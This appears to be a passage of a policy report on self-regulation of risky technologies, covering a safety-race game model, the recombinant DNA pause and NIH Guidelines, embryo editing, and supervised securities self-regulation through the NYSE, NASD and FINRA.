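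But an unsafe developer can also take the whole prize from a safe rival. Against an unsafe rival it still gets half. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Adding the two cases, the unsafe developer can win three times as much. If developers copy whoever is doing well, safety therefore prevails only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these values, both developers would be better off if both were safe, yet most developers end up unsafe.

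Han and colleagues then let the two developers promise to work safely before they start. The promise takes effect only if both sign. If a developer breaks it, either the rival or an outside institution punishes that developer by slowing it down, but no one punishes a developer for refusing to sign. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers sign, keep their word, punish cheats and work unsafely against anyone who refuses. Refusing brings no advantage, because the rival will be just as fast. If punishment is weak or sets the punisher back too much, some developers sign and cheat.

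When the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, developers who openly refuse to sign do best. Han and colleagues consider this a good outcome because fast work then benefits developers as a group, and they found that punishing all unsafe work would suppress that fast work. But in their model a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. If it would also harm bystanders, unsafe work can be bad for society even at low risk, and letting developers refuse becomes a weakness.

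The model also assumes that each developer can tell whether its rival has signed and kept the promise. It covers only promises between two developers, and Han and colleagues leave larger groups to later work. With two developers, a careful one can drop its own precautions if its rival refuses to sign. If nine out of ten firms have signed, they cannot respond to the tenth firm's refusal this way without abandoning the rule.

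## Control through research funding: recombinant DNA

Developers in the race model keep a safety promise only if somebody can punish those who break it. The biologists who paused some of their own genetic experiments in 1974 had no way to punish anyone. Two years later, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biology, made their rules a condition of its grants, so biologists who broke them could lose funding.

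### The first experiments and the 1974 letter

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. Researchers cut the DNA with bacterial enzymes that leave matching ends, so a piece from a toad, for example, will join to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their own chromosome. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which passes the toad gene to its descendants when it divides. The usual host was E. coli, which is easy to grow and also lives in the human gut.

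Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was among the first to join DNA in this way, using DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack worried that the tumour genes might get into E. coli and endanger laboratory staff. Berg could not rule out the danger, so he held off.

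In 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), built a plasmid with an antibiotic-resistance gene, put it into E. coli and found that the gene still worked. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to examine the hazards, and the Academy gave the task to Berg.

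Berg's committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, as a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA. They asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only that researchers think carefully first. They admitted that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

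The signatories also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting early the next year.

The National Library of Medicine says the pause was universally observed. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. The pause was also fairly easy to keep. Few groups could do the experiments, several of the people best placed to do them had signed the letter, and the meeting to review the pause was only months away.

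### What the scientists agreed at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Attendance was by invitation, which the organisers thought would make the discussion franker. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar bodies abroad and 21 from the news media.

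Most participants agreed that the research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out four levels of precaution.

| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
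| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; entry for laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, safety cabinets, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, weakened bacteria |
| High | Giving a very dangerous germ resistance to a useful antibiotic | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |

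The weakened bacteria were the meeting's most original idea. A bacterium that can't survive outside the laboratory is much less dangerous if spilled, so safety depends less on people using cabinets and airlocks properly. Participants sketched designs for such strains in workshops they held in their free time. They also agreed that nobody should yet clone DNA from highly dangerous germs, clone toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

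The participants debated a draft section by section and voted by show of hands. The organisers reported an "overwhelming majority" in favour of resuming most research with safeguards and did not name the dissenters. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, identifies Watson, Cohen and Boyer as opponents of the recommendations. All three had signed the letter seven months earlier. The study was a short summer project based on other people's histories, so it is less certain who the opponents were than that the vote was not unanimous.

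The draft also contained a section on checking that laboratories complied. The participants never discussed it, and Berg and colleagues dropped it from the published statement, attaching only an outline of a possible system to their own report. The scientists therefore left Asilomar without an agreed way to enforce their detailed code.

### How a code became a condition of grants

NIH had set up an advisory committee on 7 October 1974, less than three months after the letter. The committee first met immediately after Asilomar, and on its advice NIH adopted the conference's recommendations as interim guidelines. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reports that the committee circulated draft guidelines in July 1975 and that most of the critics who wrote in thought them too lax. In December members compared three versions line by line and voted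 on each item. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director, then put the result to a public meeting that included advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment.

Fredrickson released the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH (1976). Agencies normally finished an environmental review first, but Fredrickson decided not to wait, partly because laboratories without rules were more likely to let something escape, and partly because he hoped prompt publication would win over scientists whom NIH did not fund.

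The Guidelines assigned each permitted experiment a physical and a biological level of containment. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks and protective clothing. At EK1, the lowest of the three biological levels, researchers used K-12, the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, which is unlikely to settle in the human gut. At EK2, they had to use an altered strain of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, tests on animals had to confirm that survival rate. Researchers could sometimes trade one kind of containment for the other. For random fragments of primate DNA, they could use P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

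The researcher proposed a containment level, a biosafety committee at the university reviewed the laboratory, and the university gave NIH a written commitment. The national committee, later known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), advised on new bacterial strains and on cases the rules did not settle. NIH could withhold money from anyone who did not comply, which was a serious threat because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. According to the National Library of Medicine, researchers were also used to NIH committees judging their work.

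The system was weakest at detecting breaches. Early in 1977 researchers at UCSF cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but NIH's leaders learned the full story only when a *Science* reporter telephoned. The NIH office in charge had a tiny staff and often kept no record of its calls. In November a Senate subcommittee questioned Fredrickson about the affair for much of a morning.

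NIH eventually used its main penalty. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with altered genes without his university's approval. The next year NIH found that he had broken its rules, and he lost some of his grants.

### Why the rules did not bind companies

NIH had power only over the research it funded. It sent the Guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors, and other federal agencies then adopted them for research they supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) reports. For everyone else, NIH had to rely on persuasion. Fredrickson asked professional societies to endorse the Guidelines and journal editors to have authors describe their containment, which put mild pressure on any scientist who wanted to publish.

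A company that did its own research and kept the results secret had little reason to fear any of this. The same gap existed within universities. In 1977 a UCSF team under Boyer got E. coli to make somatostatin, a small human hormone. Nobody had sent NIH the usual undertaking, and the university explained that Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded the year before, had paid for the work.

### Cambridge and Congress

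Publicity about Asilomar alarmed people the scientists had hoped to reassure. Time's *Doomsday* describes a wave of frightening headlines after the conference, followed within two months by a hearing led by Senator Edward Kennedy. Kennedy objected that scientists had been making public policy in private.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the first place to pass its own law on recombinant DNA research. In 1976 its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, tried to stop the research at Harvard. At the city council's request, both universities suspended their P3 work while a board of eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and passed an ordinance that let the research resume under standards that Time called only slightly stricter than NIH's. Unlike a grant condition, a city ordinance can apply to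 a laboratory regardless of who funds it.

Other towns could have written much harsher rules, so many researchers wanted Congress to set a single national standard. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that they urged it to do so in the spring of 1977, with rules for industry as well as universities. But they disliked Kennedy's bill. Under it, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a federal commission would have licensed laboratories, sent inspectors and imposed fines of up to $10,000 a day. Six of the commission's eleven members would have come from outside biology.

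Paul Rogers's rival bill in the House ran into a dispute over whether federal rules should override local ones. Harvard lobbied for an override and withdrew its support for the bill when an amendment weakened that provision, The Harvard Crimson reported in 1978. A committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congress also could not simply extend the NIH Guidelines to companies, because NIH had built their administrative part around the grant process. It would have had to provide for inspectors and legal penalties.

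Meanwhile the case for a law was weakening. In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that researchers could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by inserting random pieces of foreign DNA. Scientists opposed to the bills argued that nobody had shown any harm. No bill passed, and by the end of 1978 Congress had largely lost interest.

### Why companies followed the rules anyway

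In 1980 the Guidelines gained a section on voluntary compliance. Companies could set up biosafety committees and have NIH review their plans, and NIH would protect their trade secrets. Leading companies took part. The Office of Technology Assessment (1981), which advised Congress on technology, reported that a presidential commission on medical ethics heard expert testimony in 1980 and found federal oversight of the biological hazards adequate in both research and industrial production.

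The threat of regulation can explain some of this compliance, since the bills of 1977 would have covered industry. But companies kept complying after the bills died, probably because they hired university scientists who already worked under the Guidelines, would need federal approval to sell a drug, and knew a court might treat a breach as evidence of negligence if anyone fell ill. Compliance was also becoming cheaper every year, so companies never had to keep following an expensive voluntary rule while their rivals ignored it.

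### Loosening the rules

The 1974 letter had asked for experiments to measure the danger. In one of the best known, NIH scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into E. coli and gave the bacteria to mice. By 1979 they had found that the virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. A more general reason for optimism was that a foreign gene usually burdens a bacterium, so the altered strain tends to lose out to its competitors. NIH calculated that a strain making up 90 per cent of a population but growing 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival would fall to one in a million within about 200 generations, or little more than a week.

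NIH loosened the Guidelines in stages, according to the Congressional Research Service. From early 1980, many researchers who used K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies, no longer had to send NIH the details of their work and could notify their local committee instead. In November NIH lowered the physical containment levels. In July 1981, after a letter from representatives of local committees, the RAC voted to exempt work with K-12 and a few other hosts.

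Strict controls remained for dangerous germs. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 report found that early fears of accidentally releasing dangerous new microbes had mostly been unfounded, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*. The tightening and loosening took about seven years, and the same scientific committee recommended both.

### The Guidelines in 2025 and 2026

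Half a century later, the Guidelines are still a condition of NIH funding. They now also cover synthetic genetic material and apply to the whole institution, so a university that takes NIH money must follow them even in recombinant work that someone else funds. This requirement closes the gap that the somatostatin experiment exposed. Every such institution must register a biosafety committee with NIH. Since June 2025, the committees have had to post their meeting minutes online, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. In 2019, a committee that advises more broadly on emerging biotechnologies replaced the RAC.

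NIH now plans to replace the Guidelines. Its director announced the project on 9 September 2025 in *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight* (Bhattacharya, 2025). He gave two reasons: some common recombinant techniques are too safe to need so much oversight, and other biological risks fall outside rules that apply only to recombinant and synthetic material.

NIH published a draft policy on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The Guidelines stay in force until NIH issues a final version, which would take effect six months after publication. NIH (2026) compares the current rules with the proposed ones.

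| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Laboratory research on anything biological that may endanger human health, including natural germs and toxins |
| Genetically modified plants | Covered | Not covered |
| Low-risk experiments that need approval | The committee must approve them | One member or a small group may approve some of them |
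| Paperwork for NIH | Annual updates on the committee | A written assurance, which NIH must approve, valid for up to four years |
| Accident reports | Available on request under freedom of information law | Posted on the institution's website |

The penalty would be the same as in 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) lists conditions on grants, termination of funding and possible effects on later awards. A company or institute that receives no NIH money would again only be "encouraged" to comply. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, reports a similar gap in a new federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

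The draft lends some support to Dickinson's warning that early rules lock in early ideas. In 1976 it made sense to regulate recombinant DNA as a technique, because it was new and nobody knew its dangers. Within five years it was clear that the danger depended mainly on the organism. NIH could easily amend the details of the Guidelines, but it took almost fifty years to propose changing what they covered.

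### Was it really a success?

Conditions strongly favoured self-regulation by the scientists. The field was small enough for most of its leaders to meet in one place, and a single agency funded most of the work. Genentech was only two months old when the Guidelines came out, so few people stood to profit from ignoring them. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Loke cites, argued in 2004 that a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach in a larger and more commercial field. The hazard also turned out to be small.

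This last point limits what we can conclude from the case. Nobody fell ill from recombinant DNA, but hardly anyone would have under weaker rules either. If the early fears had been correct, NIH would have relied on researchers to report their own mistakes to an office that could barely keep up with its telephone calls, and the UCSF affair suggests that some reports would have come late. The grant condition did, however, make the UCSF researchers give up work they badly wanted to keep while they were racing rival laboratories to clone insulin.

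Berg said of the pause on television in 1977 that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do," but he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again, Distillations recounts.

Critics of Asilomar also object to what its organisers left out, most clearly security. The letter and the conference statement are about accidents, and neither contains a plan for dealing with someone who wants to make a dangerous germ. Governments had already agreed a treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force a month after the conference, but it is only a partial answer to this criticism because it restrains states, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. NIH did list possible deliberate misuse among the issues in its 1976 environmental statement, although containment rules do little against a researcher who means harm.

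The organisers included a session on ethical and legal concerns in the programme, but the final recommendations hardly mention the subject and are almost entirely about containment. The question of whether scientists should ever alter human beings was left for later. Narrowing the agenda probably made agreement possible in four days, but it meant that people outside science had to raise the ethical questions again. In 1980 the heads of the main American Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations complained that no government body was dealing with the fundamental ethical questions, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

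The complaint about public involvement is harder to answer. The scientists who stood to gain from the research chose who could attend, and they promised participants that the recordings would serve only as an archive. Journalists attended and NIH later held open meetings, but by the time ordinary citizens could comment, the discussion had moved from whether to do the research at all to what level of containment it needed. Some people still considered public involvement in the first Guidelines inadequate. The Cambridge board's review is the best evidence that scientists had less to fear from the public than they supposed, since the research went ahead afterward under rules close to NIH's.

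### Embryo editing

Researchers tried to regulate their own work on human embryos in a similar way and failed. In 2012 scientists described CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A short piece of RNA guides its enzyme there, and laboratories can order that RNA cheaply, so researchers no longer had to design a new protein for each target. Within a few years thousands of laboratories were using CRISPR.

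Genetic changes to an embryo can pass to all its descendants. In 2015, Berg and other scientists called for restraint as Chinese researchers reported the first edits to human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until there was good evidence of safety and broad agreement in society. The organisers could not penalise anyone who ignored them, and no agency backed them.

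In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese investigators later found that he had raised the money privately, evaded supervision and used a forged ethics certificate. Vermeer's account shows that researchers who knew of the work and could have acted also failed to uphold the norm.

The spread of CRISPR explains part of the failure. In 1974 the people who could do the forbidden experiments nearly all knew one another, but in 2018 no one could have kept track of everyone able to edit an embryo. Fertility clinics were still a point of control, because an edited embryo needs one to become a baby, but this control failed because the clinic's staff were deceived or took part. He Jiankui also used private money, so he had no funder who could refuse. NIH would have no grants to withhold from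 such work in the United States either, because Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos since 1996.

The two norms also had to meet different standards. Almost every scientist kept to the norm on embryos, but one team's public violation was enough to break it. If a single group had quietly done a forbidden recombinant DNA experiment in the autumn of 1974, probably nothing would have happened, and historians might still describe the pause as universal.

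### The four figures for recombinant DNA

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Technology left its first holders | 1974 |
| First voluntary rule | 1974 |
| First enforced binding rule | 1976 |
| Coverage when that rule took effect | Roughly 90 per cent of American laboratory projects |

The first date is that of the July 1974 letter, in which Berg's committee reported that several groups were planning to use the technique. The practitioners therefore had almost no head start, but the build-up took only 23 months. The 1976 date marks the start of the grant condition, which was strong enough that the UCSF team destroyed its clones within a year. If the test were the first loss of a grant, the date would be 1981 and the build-up would have taken seven years.

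The NIH rules bound an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of recombinant DNA projects in the United States, since NIH funded the vast majority of them and only a handful of companies had started. The estimate leaves out laboratories abroad, over which NIH had no power unless it funded them. The share was probably lower by the early 1980s, because company laboratories were multiplying and followed the rules only by choice.

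## Private bodies under public supervision: securities

NIH could bind biologists within two years because nearly all of them needed its money. American stockbrokers wrote their first rules in 1792 but had no federal regulator until 1934, when more than a million people were already trading shares. The law passed that year took hold anyway, so rules do not always have to arrive before a technology spreads. Private rule-makers have worked under a public agency ever since.

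### A club with rules

Securities are tradable financial claims, mainly shares and bonds. A busy market in them developed in New York after 1790, when the new federal government issued bonds to refinance its war debts. In March 1792 a leading speculator, William Duer, went bankrupt and set off a panic. On 17 May, twenty-four brokers signed a short pact now known as the Buttonwood Agreement, after the tree under which they supposedly met. They promised to charge customers a commission of at least a quarter of one per cent and to give one another preference in their dealings.

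The first promise set a minimum price and the second kept business inside the group, so neither helped customers. Fixed commissions lasted in New York until 1975.

In 1817 the brokers adopted a constitution and founded the body that became the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Members voted on who could join and banned fictitious sales, in which traders pretend to trade in order to move a price. A state law of 1792 stopped courts from upholding contracts to sell shares that the seller did not yet own. Brokers made such contracts constantly, so the exchange had to enforce them itself, by threatening to expel members who broke them, until the state repealed the law in 1858.

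Expulsion became a heavier penalty as membership gained value. From 1868 members could sell their seats. In 1869 the exchange fixed the number of seats at 1,060, and in February 1929 one sold for $625,000.

In 1869 the exchange also began requiring companies to register their shares with an outside agent, after managers of the Erie Railway had secretly printed new shares to defeat a takeover.

### What the exchange's rules did not reach

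The NYSE could discipline only its own members. Brokers traded unlisted shares on the pavement outside the exchange, in what was called the curb market, and dealers elsewhere sold securities by post and telephone. Bucket shops took bets on share prices without buying any shares.

The exchange was also lenient with its own members. In the 1920s, groups of traders formed pools to push up the price of a stock. They bought and sold it heavily until the rising price drew in the public, then sold their holdings. The trades were real, so the ban on fictitious sales did little to stop them. Senate investigators later found that members of the exchange or their partners had taken part in pools in more than a hundred listed stocks during 1929.

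The states acted before Congress did. A 1911 Kansas law required anyone selling securities there to get a permit first. The state's bank commissioner, J. N. Dolley, said he had approved fewer than 100 of some 1,500 applicants. By 1933 every state except Nevada had a "blue-sky law", named for promoters who would sell shares in the sky itself. But a promoter could still sell by post from another state, and many of the laws exempted shares listed on the NYSE.

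Between September 1929 and July 1932 the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by 89 per cent. A House committee estimated in 1933 that half of the $50 billion of securities sold in the United States since the First World War were worthless. Ferdinand Pecora, a lawyer for the Senate's banking committee, then spent months publicly questioning bankers and brokers about their business practices.

### Two acts of Congress

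The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required all but the smallest stock exchanges to register. To register, an exchange had to have rules for disciplining its members and promise to enforce the act. The SEC could suspend an exchange, change some of its rules or expel one of its members. In 1937 it expelled Michael Meehan, a famous pool operator, for manipulating the shares of an aircraft company.

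Congress therefore left the exchanges in place and created the SEC to supervise them. William O. Douglas, who became the SEC's chairman in 1937, compared its power to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. The NRC backed peer inspection in nuclear power in a similar way.

The act did little about the several thousand dealers who traded outside the exchanges, in the "over-the-counter" market. The SEC would have needed far more staff to police them directly. The Maloney Act of 1938 instead let dealers form associations that the SEC would register and supervise. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the next year and remained the only general association of its kind.

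A dealer was free to stay out of NASD, but the 1938 act made this expensive. Dealers normally sold to one another at a discount, and the act allowed NASD members to deny that discount to non-members, who then had to pay the same prices as the public. Competition law would normally prevent rivals from acting together like this, but Congress had authorised it. In 1983 Congress required nearly every firm that trades with the public to join.

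In 1975 Congress tightened the SEC's control over the private bodies by requiring them to get its approval for most new rules. In July 2007 NASD merged with the part of the NYSE that policed member firms to form FINRA.

### How supervised self-regulation works now

FINRA membership is compulsory, so its rules cover at least one side of virtually every securities transaction in the country (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. Thomas proposes a similar body for AI developers.

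FINRA's staff develop a new rule, often with a public consultation. FINRA's board votes on it and then files it with the SEC, which also invites comments. The SEC generally has up to 240 days from publication to approve or reject it, according to FINRA (2026). Minor changes can take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. The federal workplace safety agency takes far longer to set its standards.

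FINRA's examiners visit firms on a fixed cycle, and its computers search trading data for suspicious patterns. Staff also review about 70,000 advertisements and other communications a year and send firms up to 9,000 notices to revise them. FINRA can fine firms that break the rules or make them compensate customers. It can also suspend people, bar them from the industry for life or expel a firm. Penalties listed in FINRA (2026) include a $125,000 fine for a New York firm and one-year suspensions for two people in a case where investors had not heard of warning signs about a key participant in a project.

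A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC sometimes disagrees with the private bodies it supervises. Law360's *SEC Scraps Broker's Fine But Backs Trade-Clearing Ban* reports that in August 2026 the SEC upheld a decision by the largest American clearing agency, which settles trades between brokers, to shut out a brokerage, but cancelled the brokerage's fine. The SEC can also bypass the private body and sue a firm itself.

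### Why the law could arrive late

In 1929 brokers on the country's exchanges had about 1.5 million customers, too many for any agency to watch. But customers could trade on an exchange only through a member, and the NYSE, by far the largest exchange, had only 1,375 seats. The market had grown enormously while the number of people an agency needed to supervise had hardly changed, partly because the exchange had capped its membership to keep seats valuable. The cap thus made the exchange a convenient point of control for the state.

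This case is strong evidence against the view that speed decides the outcome, if speed means growth in the number of users. The view could still hold if speed means growth in the number of brokers, which was slow, but it would then be hard to distinguish from the rival explanation that the number of points of control matters most.

The law could work because the exchanges were convenient to supervise, as they had been for a century. It came in 1934 because of the crash. Brokers had faced little prospect of federal regulation for decades, and Richard Whitney, the NYSE's president, was still fighting the bill that year, but the losses made his position untenable. The kind of harm also mattered, because a country that loses money to fraud and manipulation can still learn from the disaster and legislate afterwards.

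The method would weaken if investors stopped needing brokers. Cryptocurrency holders can already swap coins with one another through software, without using a brokerage firm that FINRA could expel.

### The president of the exchange and the price of Nasdaq shares

The system has failed often, sometimes because of its own leaders. Whitney, who ran the NYSE from 1930 to 1935, stole from a fund that supported the families of dead members. As a trustee, he pledged more than $1 million of its bonds and cash to prop up his own firm. When the other trustees finally asked for the assets in November 1937, he borrowed the money from his brother, a partner at J. P. Morgan. Several people on Wall Street now knew or suspected what he had done, but none told the SEC. The exchange's own examiners found further thefts from clients early in 1938. Whitney's firm collapsed in March, and a judge sentenced him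 to five to ten years in prison.

The scandal ended resistance by Whitney's allies to changes Douglas had demanded for months. Within weeks the exchange adopted a new constitution, with a full-time paid president and public representatives on its board.

In 1961 the SEC found that a father and son who traded on the American Stock Exchange had manipulated shares for years while the exchange's leaders failed to stop them. Congress ordered an inquiry. The SEC's Special Study, published in 1963, judged the system basically sound but made about 175 recommendations for repairing it. The number of American shareholders had grown from about 6.5 million in 1952 to 17 million in 1962, and the private bodies had not kept up. They admitted badly trained salespeople and relied heavily on committees of part-time volunteers who competed with the firms they judged. Growth did strain the institution in this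 case, but the point of control survived, and Congress tightened the law in 1964.

The next big scandal concerned Nasdaq, the electronic market that NASD had opened in 1971. Dealers there posted a price at which they would buy a share and a higher one at which they would sell it, in steps of an eighth of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported on 100 of the most active Nasdaq shares. Dealers hardly ever quoted 70 of them in odd eighths, such as $10⅛ or $10⅜, so the gap between the two prices was almost always at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at these prices lost at least $250 to the gap, instead of as little as $125.

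After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares began using odd eighths almost overnight. In August 1996, the SEC concluded that NASD, which was supposed to supervise these dealers, had failed to investigate and enforce its rules properly. The dealers had undue influence over NASD, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). NASD accepted 14 undertakings, including strong public representation in its governance, and agreed to spend $100 million on better oversight. Dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

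### Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, confessed in December 2008 that his investment business was a fraud. He had paid old clients with new clients' money. Client statements showed balances totaling about $65 billion, and clients had lost roughly $20 billion of the money they had paid in.

Madoff's firm was a FINRA member, and FINRA examined it regularly. But the fraud was in the firm's money management business, and FINRA has no authority over investment advisers, whom the SEC regulates directly. A committee of FINRA's board later concluded that FINRA's examiners had still come across facts they should have pursued.

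Madoff's fraud also exposed a weakness in relying on brokers as the point of control. Every real trade has another party who can confirm it, but Madoff mostly did not trade, so no exchange or rival dealer saw his clients' supposed transactions. His own firm held their accounts and printed their statements. An official could have discovered that the shares were missing by asking the central depository, which records who holds which shares.

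The SEC had more chances than FINRA to catch Madoff's fraud. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. Staff never checked his trades with an independent party.

### Who controls the private regulator

Critics say the industry captures bodies like FINRA and turns them to its own purposes. The fixed commissions and the Nasdaq affair are good evidence for this. Supporters reply that public agencies fail too, with the Madoff fraud as their best example. Thomas adds that technology companies already lobby governments out of public view, whereas a supervised private body has to propose its rules in the open. Thomas also reports that the SEC has repeatedly compared this model with alternatives and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture.

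The SEC is not a neutral judge of private regulation, since it would have to take over the private bodies' work if they were abolished. Its failure to catch Madoff does not clear FINRA of blame. Settling the matter would require comparing similar markets with and without private regulators, and no such comparison exists for the United States. The scandals do suggest that a second supervisor helps most when outsiders can see the evidence. Christie and Schultz needed only recorded prices to expose the Nasdaq dealers, and the SEC then forced changes that NASD had not made. Madoff's clients and examiners, by contrast, had only the papers he gave them.

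FINRA is now asking to undo part of the 1996 settlement. Public members outnumber industry members under its current by-laws, but on 2 November 2026 it proposed a smaller board with one or two more industry members than public members.

| | Current board | Proposed board |
|---|---|---|
| Size, including the chief executive | 16 to 25 | 13 to 20 |
| Majority, leaving out the chief executive | Public | Industry |
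| Longest continuous service | 6 years | 9 years |

Public members would hold between 41.7 and 47.4 per cent of the seats, not counting the chief executive's. The audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest disappeared when NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that its enforcement staff and hearing panels work independently of the board. The first argument is strong but incomplete. FINRA no longer owns a market whose dealers could pressure it, but the firms it regulates still have an interest in light rules and lenient punishment. The SEC published the proposal on 10 November and has until about July 2027 to decide. FINRA also needs separate relief from the 1996 undertaking.

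The proposal is part of FINRA Forward, a wider reform programme that began in 2025. By April 2026 FINRA had replaced a rule that required people who frequently buy and sell shares within a day to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts, and had moved some lower-risk firms from an examination every four years to one every six. On 22 October the SEC approved a rule that lets brokers present projected returns (Mark, 2026, *SEC clears landmark FINRA marketing rule today allowing projected investment returns*). A plan to narrow the rules on brokers' outside work drew more than 2,000 comments, and on 1 May the SEC opened proceedings to decide whether to approve it. FINRA's board approved four more proposals in June.

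Two outside experts reviewed FINRA's enforcement and made 23 recommendations on 30 June, many of them in response to firms' complaints. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, wrote in an introduction to their report that FINRA stands out for focusing on the "right outcome" rather than the number of cases or the size of fines, according to Ascent RegTech's *FINRA Progress Report*, a blog post from a company that sells compliance software. That focus could mean better-chosen cases or more lenient enforcement.

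PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, has objected to another part of the reforms. In May 2026 it urged FINRA to drop most of its suggested changes to arbitration, the private hearings in which customers bring claims against brokers. PIABA argued that the changes would make claims easier to dismiss before a hearing and would shrink the pool of arbitrators. Its members earn their living from such claims, but the complaint is consistent with the reforms overall, most of which reduce burdens on firms. One significant exception is a plan to let firms delay suspicious payments to protect customers from fraud.

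### *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*

In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a hearing panel ruled against Alpine, ordered its expulsion, and told it to stop the conduct and repay more than $2.3 million. Alpine sued that October, arguing that FINRA's power to punish firms is unconstitutional.

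Alpine's main argument has two branches, one treating FINRA as part of the government and the other as private. Under the first, the president must be able to appoint and remove FINRA's leaders, as with other powerful officials. Under the second, Congress has handed public power to a private company, which the Constitution permits only when a public body stays in charge.

In April 2023 FINRA began an expedited proceeding to expel Alpine, alleging that the firm had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and charged over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. The federal appeals court in Washington paused the proceeding, then held in November 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm this way before the SEC had reviewed the decision. It let the rest of the case continue. Besides the constitutional problem, the judges were concerned that a firm that cannot trade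 might go out of business before its appeal is heard.

Alpine asked the Supreme Court to go further, but on 2 June 2025 the Court declined to hear the case, giving no reasons. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) suggests that the justices may have accepted the Justice Department's argument that this was a poor case for deciding such large questions, because the lower courts had ruled only on a temporary order. On the same day, FINRA filed a rule change to give firms facing the most severe penalties more time to seek SEC review, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025).

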